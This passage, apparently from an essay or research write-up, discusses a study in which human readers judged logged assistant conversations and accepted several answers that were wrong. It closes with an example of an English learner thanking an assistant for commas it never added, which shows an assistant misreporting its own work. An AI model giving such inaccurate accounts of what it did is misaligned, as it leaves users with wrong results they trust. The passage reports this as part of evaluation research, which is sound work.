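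Real users may well miss some of an assistant's errors. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read logged conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. The researchers count six answers that looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. The readers were judging someone else's conversation, and people may be more alert to errors in answers they need. If they aren't, an assistant that waits for corrections will leave some of them with the wrong answer, like the English learner who thanked the assistant for commas it never added.
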